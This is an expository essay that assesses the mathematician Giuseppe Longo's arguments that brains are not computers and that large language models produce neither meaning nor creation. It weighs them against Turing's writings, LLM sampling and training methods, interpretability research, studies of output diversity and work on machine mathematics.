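# Giuseppe Longo's criticism of AI hype and large language models

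## Who Longo is and why he denies that the brain is a digital computer

Giuseppe Longo (born in Rome in 1947) is an Italian mathematician and a persistent critic of artificial intelligence. He also criticises the habit, much older than chatbots, of describing life and thought as computation. He took his doctorate at Pisa in 1971 and taught logic and then computer science there. In 1990 he joined the CNRS, the French national research organisation, at the École normale supérieure in Paris, where he is now research director emeritus. His early work was on the lambda-calculus, a formal language of functions from the 1930s that underlies much of the theory of programming languages. In the 1990s he began to study how people acquire mathematical concepts, and he later turned to theoretical biology, working partly with the cancer researchers Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein.

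Longo develops his critique in four books. The subtitle of *Matematica e senso* (2022) means "so as not to become machines". *Le cauchemar de Prométhée* (2023) is about the sciences and their limits, and *L'empire numérique* (2025), written with Jean Lassègue, extends the critique to politics. *The Organism Is a Theory* (Longo and Nocek, 2025) collects six of Longo's earlier essays, some co-written, and a conversation the two men held over four days in June 2022. Adam Nocek, a philosopher of technology at Arizona State University, also wrote the opening and closing chapters. The book has a 2025 copyright but went on sale in January 2026.

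Longo attacks the digital myth, the belief that nature, life and thought are at bottom the processing of discrete signs, so that a computer could reproduce or surpass them. (Discrete here means in separate units, like letters or the 0s and 1s of a computer.) In an interview with Paolo Bartolini, he called it the "everything is information" myth. In *Da Giuseppe Longo ad Alan Turing* (Longo, 2021), he complains of a "computational madness" in which people take everything for discrete computation, including the universe, the brain, DNA and the economy. The text is an open letter to Alan Turing, the English mathematician who founded the theory of computing. Longo dated it July 2015 and published it in English in 2018 as *Letter to Alan Turing*.

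Some people do hold this view. The letter quotes Stephen Wolfram, who can imagine a universe that operates like a Turing machine, and Gregory Chaitin, who describes life as "randomly evolving software". Few engineers need to believe this to build a chatbot, and a good argument against the belief is not necessarily an argument against the chatbot. But the common expectation that a faster computer will be a better brain seems obvious if the brain is already a computer.

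Longo told Bartolini that the computer is "a fantastic tool when soundly used", and his papers give many examples of good uses, such as simulations that have almost replaced wind tunnels in aircraft design and virtual experiments that anyone can repeat without limit.

### What the theory of computation established

In the 1930s logicians wanted an exact definition of calculating by rule. A function from whole numbers to whole numbers is computable if a clerk could work out its value for any input by following a finite list of instructions, without needing to understand them. Kurt Gödel, building on Jacques Herbrand's work, made this idea precise with systems of equations, and Alonzo Church did so with the lambda-calculus. In 1936 Turing imagined a person calculating on squared paper and broke the work into its smallest steps. His machine has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads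 one square at a time, finding a 0 or a 1. That symbol and the machine's current internal state, one of finitely many, determine what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

Between 1936 and 1940, Turing, Stephen Kleene and others proved that these definitions, which look nothing alike, pick out exactly the same functions. They did so by showing how to translate a calculation in one system into a calculation in another. So it doesn't matter which formal language one uses, whether one writes numbers in decimal or binary, or what the machine is made of. Longo told Bartolini that students built a slow but working Turing machine out of Lego at a 2012 conference in Manchester for Turing's centenary. This is the origin of the distinction between software and hardware, since one can take a program from one machine and run it on another.

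Longo admires this result and spent the first half of his career on mathematics that grew out of it. He complains that people he calls "the mystics" mistook a fact about functions on whole numbers for a fact about everything. The theory came out of logic and arithmetic. In a later paper on incomputability in physics and biology, he points out that physical measurement, our only access to the world, played no part in it.

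Longo thinks the mistake has done most harm in biology. Walter Gilbert, one of the leaders of the Human Genome Project, wrote in 1992 that people would soon be able to put their genetic information on a compact disc and say "Here is a human being, this is me!" This treats the genome as software and the cell as mere hardware. Longo answers with the Lego machine. He says biologists will have separated the software of life from its hardware when they can put a cell's program into DNA built from Lego and get a cell that works. At present they move real DNA, or pieces of it, into a membrane from another cell, where what a stretch of DNA does depends on the molecules around it, the tissue and the whole organism.

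The example is a good one, but it proves a little less than Longo wants. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised a bacterial genome from a sequence in a computer file and put it into a cell of a related species, which then lived and divided under the new genome. The sequence could pass through a digital file, but the cellular machinery that reads it could not, and the team still needed a living cell. That is a real limit on the software metaphor, but it does not tell us much about brains. Even if a cell has no software in Longo's sense, the brain's way of solving problems could still run on some other material. To rule that out he needs another argument, which he takes from physics.

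### The restart argument

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. Then a machine takes the man's place. Will the interrogator go wrong as often as before? Longo (2002), in *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, leaves the man and the woman aside and examines what most later readers took from the game, the idea that a digital machine and a human brain are functionally equivalent. (An English version followed in 2008.)

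Longo begins by defending Turing against those readers. Turing called his computer a discrete-state machine, one that moves by steps between clearly separate states, and he wrote that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine". His reason was that if the impulse arriving at a neuron is even slightly stronger or weaker, the impulse that the neuron sends on may be very different. Turing saw the same sensitivity in the universe at large, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Longo thinks we should call this Turing's electron effect, since it came a decade before the famous butterfly effect.

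The background is a dispute about prediction. Pierre-Simon Laplace held that exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future. He also assumed that small errors about the present would lead only to small errors about the future. Henri Poincaré showed in the 1890s that this assumption fails, even for a few bodies moving under gravity. Physicists took a long time to absorb this result. In 1986 James Lighthill, then head of the international association for mechanics, apologised on behalf of his profession for misleading the educated public about it. Longo would like to see similar self-criticism from scientists who study the mind.

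Longo argues against the equivalence of brain and machine by comparing what happens when discrete-state machines and physical systems are restarted. A discrete-state machine has exact access to its data, so a second run from the same number, say 0.3, repeats the first exactly. Measuring a physical system gives only an interval, so "the same starting point" can only mean somewhere inside the same interval. If the system is unstable, differences too small to measure grow until they are visible, and the second run departs from the first. Restarting both from the same conditions and comparing the runs therefore shows which one is the machine. Longo says a turbulent river would diverge from its first run almost at once, and a double pendulum only a little later.

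One of his own examples shows how fast the differences grow. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and replace it, over and over, by 4x(1 − x). From 0.3 the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Now make a second run from 0.3000001. To follow the gap between the runs, write x as sin²θ. Since

4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

each step just doubles the angle θ, and with it the difference between two angles. In terms of x the gap roughly doubles too. After ten steps the runs still agree to about three decimal places. After 23 steps the gap has grown by a factor of 2²³, or about 8.4 million, and a difference that began at one ten-millionth is now of order one: the first run stands near 0.86 and the second near 0.07. In the letter Longo gives the figure for a much finer measurement. A difference in the fifteenth decimal takes about 50 steps to fill the whole range, as it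 should, because 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵.

Every time the computer starts at 0.3, the twenty-third value will be 0.86. A physical system with the same kind of instability cannot repeat its values this way, because nobody can put it back at exactly 0.3.

The example also catches Turing in a slip, as Longo notes. Turing wrote that for discrete-state machines "reasonably accurate knowledge" of the state at one moment gives reasonably accurate knowledge any number of steps later. It does not. An onlooker who knows the starting number to six decimals has no idea what the twenty-third value will be, even though a computer is producing it. The computer's peculiarity is only that its own starting point is exact, so that the run can recur. (Real chips do go wrong now and then, for instance when a cosmic ray hits them, but so rarely that a few repetitions would give the machine away.)

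### Turing's reply, and Longo's answer to it

Turing anticipated this difficulty. He granted that a discrete machine must differ from a continuous one, but denied that the interrogator could use the difference. He gave the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked by continuous motion and gave slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would type. But if asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with sensible probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

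This defeats the restart test in its simple form, because a machine that draws its answers partly by chance does not repeat itself either. Today's language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so they rarely give the same long answer twice. Longo objects that a program's random numbers come from a formula, so they too would recur after a perfect restart. That is true of many programs, but a chip can also take random numbers from electrical noise, which do not recur.

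Dice and lottery draws are so unstable that no known method can tell their record from a random list, so a machine can imitate them without being detected. Longo therefore picks a system that is only moderately unstable, whose past leaves some trace in its future. From the record of such a system, a good mathematician can sometimes work out the underlying law and will notice that random numbers do not obey it. The programmer can respond by simulating the system properly and adding small random disturbances on the second run, and Longo admits that the machine may then win. He then turns to turbulence, where eddies can last far longer than statistics would suggest, and argues that a random nudge in the middle of the calculation may break up an eddy in a way that would not happen in a river. He calls this a thesis and bases it on old experience with numerical methods, not on a proof.

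It also has a gap, because the programmer can alter the starting values by less than anyone could measure instead of disturbing the calculation halfway through. The second run still solves the same equations, and no instrument could distinguish its start from the first, which is also true of the physical system when it is restarted. Weather forecasters vary the starting values this way every day when they run a model many times. An expert might still find fault with the equations, or with how the computer approximates them, but could no longer object that the machine repeats itself.

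All of this concerns pendulums and rivers. Longo discusses the contest with a human being only in a footnote. He suggests asking the person and the machine a thousand questions, then asking the same questions again the next day. The person's answers will differ but keep a continuity of meaning. Merely shuffling the wording of the machine's answers would be an attempt to cheat, and the question of meaning would expose it. He adds that this goes beyond the modest ambitions of the paper. It certainly goes beyond the mathematics, because the argument no longer relies on instability.

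Turing's reply was a good forecast about the game, though its date was too early. He expected that by 2000 a machine would have about a 30 per cent chance of fooling its questioner over five minutes. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) concludes that machines can now pass by appearing human to ordinary people in conversation. The paper notes that Turing had hoped instead for "child machines", inspired by the development of the human cortex, which people would raise as they raise children.

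### Imitating a brain and doing what it does

Longo would not count the result against him, because he separates imitation, which only has to fool an observer, from modelling, which means proposing causes and can turn out to be wrong. His favourite example of a model is again Turing's work, the 1952 paper on how patterns form in living things. Chemicals react and spread through a uniform mixture until a tiny fluctuation grows into a visible form, and no program directs the process. Longo is plainly right that we learn nothing about how a brain works from success in the game, because any method of fooling the observer counts.

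Longo told Bartolini that modern neural networks are a tentative model of the brain and a much more effective approach than the older AI, which worked by formal deduction. But he still considers them "remote shadows" of an animal brain. They turn inputs into outputs, whereas a brain is always active, and its activity goes out of control when it gets no sensation at all.

So far the argument supports the conclusion that a brain is not a discrete-state machine, which Turing had said in 1950. It does not settle whether such a machine could do what a brain does. Functionalists, who hold that a thought is defined by the role it plays and not by the material it occurs in, can accept everything Longo says about pendulums and still believe that it could. Turing himself allowed that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does.

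It is also unclear why exact repetition should matter. If someone could return a person to their exact state of a minute ago, and the person then gave the same answer in the same words, it would be strange to conclude that no thinking had taken place. There is some reason to doubt that thought depends on differences too fine to measure, since heat constantly disturbs every neuron and people still get seven times eight right. Longo insists that a brain in a body stabilises its own instabilities, in a way that mathematics still describes badly. But if the patterns that matter survive these disturbances, a discrete machine might approximate them well enough.

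Longo answers that functionalism just repeats the split between software and hardware, which living matter does not have. This position is consistent, but the physics of unstable systems does not establish it. To hold it, he has to explain what a living body contributes to thought that no program could, and his explanation is about meaning.

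## What Longo says language models do, and why he calls it neither meaning nor creation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes some text and calculates how likely each possible next piece is. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A chatbot writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and calculating again. Longo, in *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations* (2025), starts from this calculation. He points out that "Yes, I love my cat" is more probable than the same words jumbled, and that after "Marie's favourite dish is" the word "pizza" is more probable than "wood". The model supplies the probability of each word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

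P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

This much is right, but Longo thinks the distribution covers sequences that already exist in some corpus. He pictures the machine searching a vast stored network of sentences, like a much more powerful Google.

A language model can't work by looking up earlier copies of a text, because almost any paragraph a person types into a chatbot is new. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, while Longo's own figure for the training text of GPT-4 is 13 trillion tokens, or about 10¹³. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber everything anyone has written. The model therefore has to give probabilities to text that was not in its training data. It does this with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps to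 make the token that actually came next more probable. After training, the model keeps the weights but not the text. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, compares this to a network that has learned from pictures of cats. It can recognise a cat in a picture it never received, and this ability is spread across the weights.

Models do, however, memorise some passages word for word. Many chatbots can also search the web, but a separate tool fetches the page, which then becomes part of the text that the model continues.

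### Where the chance comes in

The simplest way to write with an LLM is to take the likeliest token every time. Longo calls this breadth-first search, which is nearly the opposite of what happens. A breadth-first search would follow every continuation, 50,000 of them after one token and 2.5 billion after two. Taking the likeliest token follows a single path and drops the rest. (Longo also mentions beam search, a real method that keeps a handful of the best partial sentences.)

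Longo's main charge is that the makers of language models added randomness to give an illusion of creativity, because a machine that always picks the most likely token will answer the same question in the same words. He names two techniques, top-k and top-p sampling. Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the two most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, giving 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 adds tokens, most likely first, until their total probability reaches at least 0.9. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, so it keeps three tokens and rescales their probabilities to about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16.

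Both techniques reduce randomness. The model outputs a set of probabilities, and the most direct way to use them is to draw from all four tokens. Under top-k, the last two tokens, which would have come up one time in five, never appear. Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, describe these techniques as restrictions that make the output more reliable and less diverse. They say the same of temperature, a setting τ that raises each probability to the power 1/τ before rescaling. At τ = 0.5 the four probabilities become roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

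Leaving some chance in also helps because text built only from the likeliest tokens tends to repeat itself. Longo did not invent the association between randomness and creativity. Havlík, who is on the other side of the argument, also describes these settings as making results more random and thus more "creative", and he too puts the word in quotation marks. Longo is right that a random draw adds only variety.

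Even with the random draw switched off, a model often gives different answers to the same question. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues explain in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (2025) that computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding matters. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Large models spread their sums over many processors, so the order can vary, and a tiny difference can grow until a different token scores highest. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab put one question to an open model a thousand times without random sampling and got 80 different answers. When its engineers kept the order of the arithmetic the same each time, all thousand answers were identical.

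The most serious gap in Longo's account is the training that comes after the corpus. In reinforcement learning the model generates answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the weights shift towards what scored well. In a common version of this method, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier self. Take an answer that the old model gave once in a hundred tries. Let it earn a reward of 1, let everything else earn 0, and set β at 0.1. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the new model gives that answer more than 99 per cent of the time. How often people wrote such things no longer decides the matter.

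In *Matematica e Senso. Per non divenir macchine*, a talk on his 2022 book, Longo made a stronger technical claim that has not held up. He said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could do little except play Go, and that a theorem ruled out a more general system, so every new field would need a mathematician to build a new technique. The theorem, by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, concerns a learning problem over an infinite set of possible examples, where the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a successful learner exists. It does not rule out one method working on many finite tasks. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method in 2017, and the same LLM can translate a letter and write a computer program.

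### Is it only correlation?

Longo describes an LLM as reproducing correlations between words, and none of these corrections shows that it does more. Finding out whether it does requires looking inside the model. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built an approximate copy of the network out of features, which are patterns of activity that each correspond to something recognisable, and mapped which features drive which others. A group of features for Texas became active between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". Because a bare association between the two cities could have given the same answer, the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

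That is hard to explain if the model is only a list of word associations. The model learned from correlations, but what it learned includes an intermediate step that someone can change with a predictable effect. The evidence is patchy, since the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes the same research for a less flattering finding, that explaining even simple answers seems to require an enormous diagram of causes. Having a usable stand-in for Texas also doesn't mean the model knows what Texas is, in the sense Longo cares about.

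### Hurricanes and history

Longo could accept all this and still say that the machine has created nothing. He separates emergence, the appearance of large-scale patterns from many interacting parts, from what he calls novelty production, the making of new forms, functions or meanings in a history. A hurricane is an example of emergence. Nobody can predict its exact shape, but a meteorologist can say beforehand which quantities will describe it, such as pressure, temperature and wind speed, and the storm stays within the space of their possible values. In his 2024 slides *Extended Criticality in Biology*, Longo adds that the parts of such a system are generic, meaning that one molecule will do as well as another, whereas the organisms in an ecosystem are specific because each is the result of its own history.

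Evolution changes the list of quantities itself. In a 2012 paper with Maël Montévil and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, Longo used the example of the swim bladder, the air sac that keeps a fish at its depth. It evolved from the lungs of early fish, and once it existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside it. No one describing those early fish could have listed "lives in a swim bladder" as a possible way of life.

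Longo grants that AlphaGo reached original configurations, partly by playing against itself, but the rules of Go already fixed every legal position, about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ of them. In his talk, he defines creativity as the invention of new possibilities, so inventing Go was creative in a way that finding new positions within its rules is not. He compares the machine to a cloud in which we are surprised to find an aunt's profile.

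Others share his view. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, argue that current AI is to some extent unpredictable but not "unprestatable", meaning that its space of possibilities does not change in ways nobody could have stated in advance. *State Space Paradox of Computational Research in Creativity* (2024) makes the same distinction between digital systems, which work within a given space, and people, whose space evolves.

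LLMs seem less like hurricanes than Longo thinks, even by his own criterion of whether a system's parts are specific and historical or generic. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems whose structure comes out of simple, nearly identical parts, such as crystals, from systems that take in structure from complicated surroundings, with each part adjusted individually. They put brains, economies and LLMs in the second group. Longo partly recognizes the difficulty when he writes that the network's nodes are in a way specific and historical, because people wrote the sentences behind them, but that the mathematics treats them as generic. Yet the nodes are not sentences, and training gives each weight its own value through a particular history of text.

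Krakauer and colleagues complain that AI researchers use "emergence" for any sudden jump in ability, such as the rise in accuracy on three-digit addition from 1 per cent with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. They want evidence that the model has formed a simpler internal description and uses it to produce the ability. Their best candidate is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal picture of the board, though they question how compact the picture is and how far the network relies on it. Even that would be only an emergent capability, and they think a calculator has capabilities of the same kind by design. They reserve the word "intelligence" for doing more with less, as a mathematician does with a few ideas that apply in many places. Their objection, unlike Longo's,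 is about efficiency, and a better model could overcome it.

Defenders of emergence in LLMs mostly don't address Longo's objection. Havlík argues that the models' abilities are genuinely emergent, like those of other complex systems in nature, and reports that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter a trained network as much as starting again from random values. Longo would agree that this is emergence, since he says the same about hurricanes. Marín (2025), in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, uses Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists, to explain why abilities appear suddenly in larger models. But Kauffman himself has now endorsed the opposite view of what such machines can create.

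### What a body is supposed to add

Longo thinks a machine cannot open new possibilities of meaning because meaning begins with a living body that moves and wants things. His favourite illustration is the cartoonist Plantu's single-line drawing of the French president Jacques Chirac. In *Des hommes et des machines*, Longo (2019) says that everyone who was an adult in 2002 recognises Chirac in it. He explains this with the mathematician René Thom's distinction between saliences, the visible features of a thing, and pregnances, the features that matter to us. We can recognise a school friend by their smile after thirty years, even though nearly every salience has changed.

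Forgetting is part of this, as when a child learning to catch a ball has to ignore its colour. An eagle spots a mouse behind a bush 200 metres away but ignores a photograph of a mouse one metre away. Longo grants that a deep-learning program can extract a stable pattern of salient features from a million labelled pictures, but it has no hunger or affection to determine which details matter. A frightened child who once dares to stroke a cat, with a parent close by, will remember for life what a cat is.

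Longo cited as evidence programs that mistook black and yellow stripes for a school bus and a parking sign for a well-stocked refrigerator. Those programs were clearly relying on details that people ignore. But if such mistakes show that meaning is absent, a drop in their number should be slight evidence that it is present, and Longo doesn't allow for this. The caricature example is also weaker than it looks. In the 1980s Susan Brennan wrote a program that measured how a face differed from the average face and exaggerated the differences, and people recognised the results. So statistics can capture at least some of what matters in a face, without any affection for its owner. Capturing the thrust of Chirac's chin may take more, because it is a gesture as well as a shape.

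Longo also says that if a model's output makes sense, it does so because people wrote the sentences the model was trained on. This is mostly true as a point about origins, since a network trained on random strings would produce random strings. Reinforcement learning weakens the point somewhat, because a model that learns to write programs by running them against tests is corrected partly by whether the programs work, and not only by sentences people wrote, though people usually chose the tests. People also get their language from other people.

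Longo answers with the example of a jazz singer. She too inherits her material, a standard that everyone in the room knows, but she takes a risk when she changes a few notes in front of an audience, and he says that emotion and the sense of risk shape what she invents. This is convincing as a description of performing, because it explains why she dares to change the notes and why the audience is tense. But it doesn't explain why the new notes are good. A listener could judge them from a recording alone, without knowing whether anyone had been afraid.

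### Does the output stay near the average?

Longo claims that methods based on probability and optimisation impose averages, a kind of mechanised common sense, whereas human invention goes against average thinking. This claim can be tested by measurement. The title of another of his essays, *The Evil of Banality* (2025), reverses Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil".

Xie and Xie tested something close to this. They asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans from a long-running survey. Given only age, race and gender, it gave similar people much the same figure, so its answers varied far less than real incomes did. Its answers varied more when they added occupation and past earnings. This is weak evidence about creativity, because someone who knows only a person's age, race and gender ought to guess near the average. Their second test is more relevant. They took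 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had ChatGPT write new ones from the subject alone, from the title, from a summary, or by polishing the full original. The less information it had, the more its abstracts resembled one another, and only the polished versions came close to the variety of the originals. The human authors still had an advantage in this test, since each had their own research to describe.

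Liwei Jiang and colleagues got a cleaner result in 2025 by asking 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, with random sampling on. The answers formed two main groups, the larger comparing time to a river and the smaller to a weaver. A group of poets would surely give more varied answers, so Longo can fairly cite this result. Part of the cause may be the training that corrects a model after it has learned from the corpus. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, notes that human raters tend to reward what most of them like, which narrows style.

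Results are mixed when people work with language models. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, and those who could take ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers rated higher but that resembled one another more. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then asked for an idea of their own. Those who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of ideas, but the individual ideas were no more creative. The tasks may explain the difference, because the story writers could simply adopt GPT-4's ideas. Ghafouri predicts a similar mix over time, with a loss of variety followed by new combinations across fields, but only if people select and rework the output. He has no new data for this prediction.

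There is good evidence that models give similar answers when their instructions contain little detail. The similarity comes from how people have trained and used them, and the settings that Longo blames for faking creativity are partly responsible. It does not follow from the use of probabilities. "Pizza" is a likely end to the sentence about Marie, but it is not an average of all dishes, and a long, unusual prompt can make an unusual continuation the likely one.

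### Could any result count against him?

Suppose someone trained a model only on texts from before a certain date, and it produced a concept that people introduced later. Longo could say that the words were a lucky arrangement until a reader gave them meaning, as someone might see their aunt in a cloud. But he could say the same of any text, so no text could prove him wrong.

The fixed space of possibilities supports Longo's argument less than it seems to. The possible sequences of tokens are fixed in advance, but so are the possible sequences of letters, and *Don Quixote* was one of them before Cervantes was born. If that does not count against Cervantes, it cannot by itself count against a machine. The new possibilities have to lie in what people can mean and do. An observer could check whether an idea that first came from a machine gave people new things to think about, as the swim bladder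 gave the worm somewhere to live. Longo would presumably credit the people who took the idea up, but then the dispute is about who deserves the credit, not what the machine can produce.

Other writers have proposed tests that a machine could pass or fail. Karelin and colleagues would look for systems that are unpredictable by nature and still respond sensibly to their context. By their criteria, a system fails if removing its randomness changes nothing important. The thousand identical answers suggest that present LLMs fail, since there is no sign that fixing the order of the additions made the model any worse. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) requires only that a system be able to generate novel and valuable things repeatedly, with or without intention. LLMs can meet that standard, but it leaves out the emotion and risk that Longo considers central.

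His claim that machines only recombine and never invent a concept is more open to challenge. It could be tested in mathematics, which he himself describes as the permanent invention of new concepts and structures.

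## Whether machines can invent mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of Longo's view because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. If mathematics is permanent invention, as he holds, then deducing theorems from given axioms is only part of it. In his 2025 essay on language models, Longo adds that every new proof needs new concepts, but in *The Systemic Unity in Mathematics and Science* (Longo, 2025) he limits this claim to profound and original proofs of important theorems.

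Many new proofs adapt a known method to a slightly different case, so the stronger claim can be true only if small novelties count as new concepts. Longo seems willing to count them. In *Science, Problem Solving and Bibliometrics* (2014), he describes a mathematician who is dissatisfied with the usual tools, steps aside and invents new structures, "maybe by minor variants of existing ones".

One of his examples is about that size. The story goes that a teacher told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss wrote the row twice, the second time backwards:

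1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100
100 + 99 + 98 + … + 1

The 100 columns each add up to 101, which makes 10,100. That is twice the sum, so the answer is 5,050. The original row has no such symmetry, and Gauss created it by writing the numbers down again in reverse. The same trick gives n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. One can also prove this formula by induction, which means checking it for 1 and then showing that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. The second step works because n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. But induction only confirms a formula that somebody has already thought of.

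This fairly illustrates what Longo means by invention, though a computer could find the formula without Gauss's symmetry. The gaps between the sums 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 grow by one each time, so a program that fits a quadratic to the first three sums will get n(n + 1)/2.

His larger examples are harder to imitate. Parallel lines never meet, but in a Renaissance painting of a tiled floor they meet at a point on the horizon. Longo traces this projective point to painters of the Annunciation, who wanted to suggest the infinity of God after more than a thousand years of theological debate about it. Geometers later adopted the idea. If one adds a "point at infinity" for each direction in the plane, any two lines meet exactly once. Longo also cites the Sun-centred system, which he says nobody could have deduced from the data because it came from choosing to look at the planets from the Sun's point of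 view.

He argues in *In dialogo* (Longo, Sarti and Zalamea, 2025) that numbers and shapes are not "already there" in nature. People made them by acting, for example by joining stars into constellations or drawing the outline of a bison on a cave wall, although a real bison has no outline. He sees Euclid's line, a length without thickness, as a descendant of those drawings. This may well be how people arrived at their mathematical concepts, but it leaves open whether a machine that has learned the concepts from people can add to them.

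### Two things machines were not supposed to do

In *L'intelligence mathématique, l'infini et les machines*, Longo (1999) claimed that one often cannot prove a statement A by induction directly and has to prove a stronger statement B that implies it. Suppose A is "the sum of the first n odd numbers is a perfect square". The first four sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so A looks true. But knowing only that the sum so far is some square isn't enough to prove the next case, because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to an arbitrary square need not give another square. If B is "the sum of the first n odd numbers is n²", the step is easy, since n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

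Oddly, a stronger statement, B, is often easier to prove than the original. Longo said that there is no rule for choosing B from the infinitely many candidates, and that mathematicians choose by analogy with proofs they have seen elsewhere. He concluded that no machine could make the choice in a new proof. He called this an insurmountable obstacle to the view that thinking is computation, and recommended that people pick the hypothesis and computers do the thousands of routine steps.

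This claim was too strong even in 1999. Robert Boyer and J Moore's theorem-proving program had been trying out stronger hypotheses by rule of thumb for twenty years, with modest success. Longo was right that choosing a hypothesis well is hard and that experience of other proofs helps. But LLMs learn from a great many examples, so his account of how mathematicians choose is almost a reason to expect that an LLM could learn to choose too.

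In the 2025 essay, Longo makes a newer claim that LLMs cannot produce the proofs by contradiction that classical logic needs. Such a proof assumes that a statement is false and derives an absurdity. Longo reasons that this requires paths through a network of text that are too long for present methods, and perhaps for any, and he cites a 2023 paper by R. Oldenburg in support. His argument has some merit, because an LLM does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. But it can write its steps down and continue from them, so it can do more computation for a long argument by using more tokens. Proofs by contradiction also need not be especially long. In formal logic they take one extra rule, which lets a prover conclude A after showing that "not A" leads to an absurdity.

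### The argument from incompleteness

Longo's most ambitious argument comes from logic, his own field. Formal arithmetic consists of a short list of axioms for the whole numbers, together with induction for every property that can be written in its language. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that this system, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute a certain statement G, and cannot prove its own consistency. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that the mind is not a machine, because people can see that G is true while a machine working from the axioms cannot prove it.

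Longo doesn't accept this argument. He calls the fascination with Gödel's theorem "gödelite", as if it were an inflammation, and the English version of his 1999 essay is subtitled "beyond the Goedelitis". He points out that Gödel's first theorem doesn't settle whether G or its negation is true. Anyone who calls G true has to prove it, and the proof assumes that arithmetic is consistent. So "true but unprovable" only means unprovable in one system and provable by stronger means. He criticises both those who think people have the same limits as the machine and those who invoke mystical or quantum powers of insight.

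He prefers to argue from theorems that mathematicians have proved. His favourite is Harvey Friedman's finite form of Joseph Kruskal's theorem about trees, which are diagrams that branch out from a root and never loop back. Friedman proved that for any number k there is a length n such that, in any list of n trees where the first has at most k + 1 points, the second at most k + 2 and so on, some earlier tree fits inside a later one. All the lists and trees are finite, so one can translate the theorem into a statement about whole numbers. Formal arithmetic can prove it for any particular k, in principle by going through all the lists, but cannot prove it for every k at once.

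The usual proof is by contradiction. If the theorem failed for some k, there would be lists of every length in which no earlier tree fits inside a later one, and one could build an infinite list of the same kind from them. One then chooses such an infinite list whose first tree is as small as possible. Among those that start with that tree, one chooses a list whose second tree is as small as possible, and so on. Cutting the roots off some of the trees then produces an even smaller list of the same kind, which contradicts the way the list was chosen.

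Each choice of a smallest tree uses the principle that every nonempty collection of whole numbers has a least member. In *The Cognitive Foundations of Mathematics* (2005), Longo asks readers to check this on the number line in their heads. Only finitely many whole numbers come before any given member of the collection, so one member must come first, even if nobody can compute which. Formal arithmetic has this principle only for collections definable in its own language, and the proof needs it for some that aren't. Longo calls this "a problem for the machines but not for humans". He thinks that people rely here on an old habit of arranging things in space, and that no manipulation of meaningless signs can replace it.

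The standard reply is that a computer doesn't have to work in formal arithmetic. In set theory, one can state the principle for all collections of whole numbers and write out the proof of Friedman's theorem in full. The proof is about infinite lists, but it is a finite text that a program can check line by line. Christian Sternagel published a computer-checked proof of Kruskal's original theorem in 2013.

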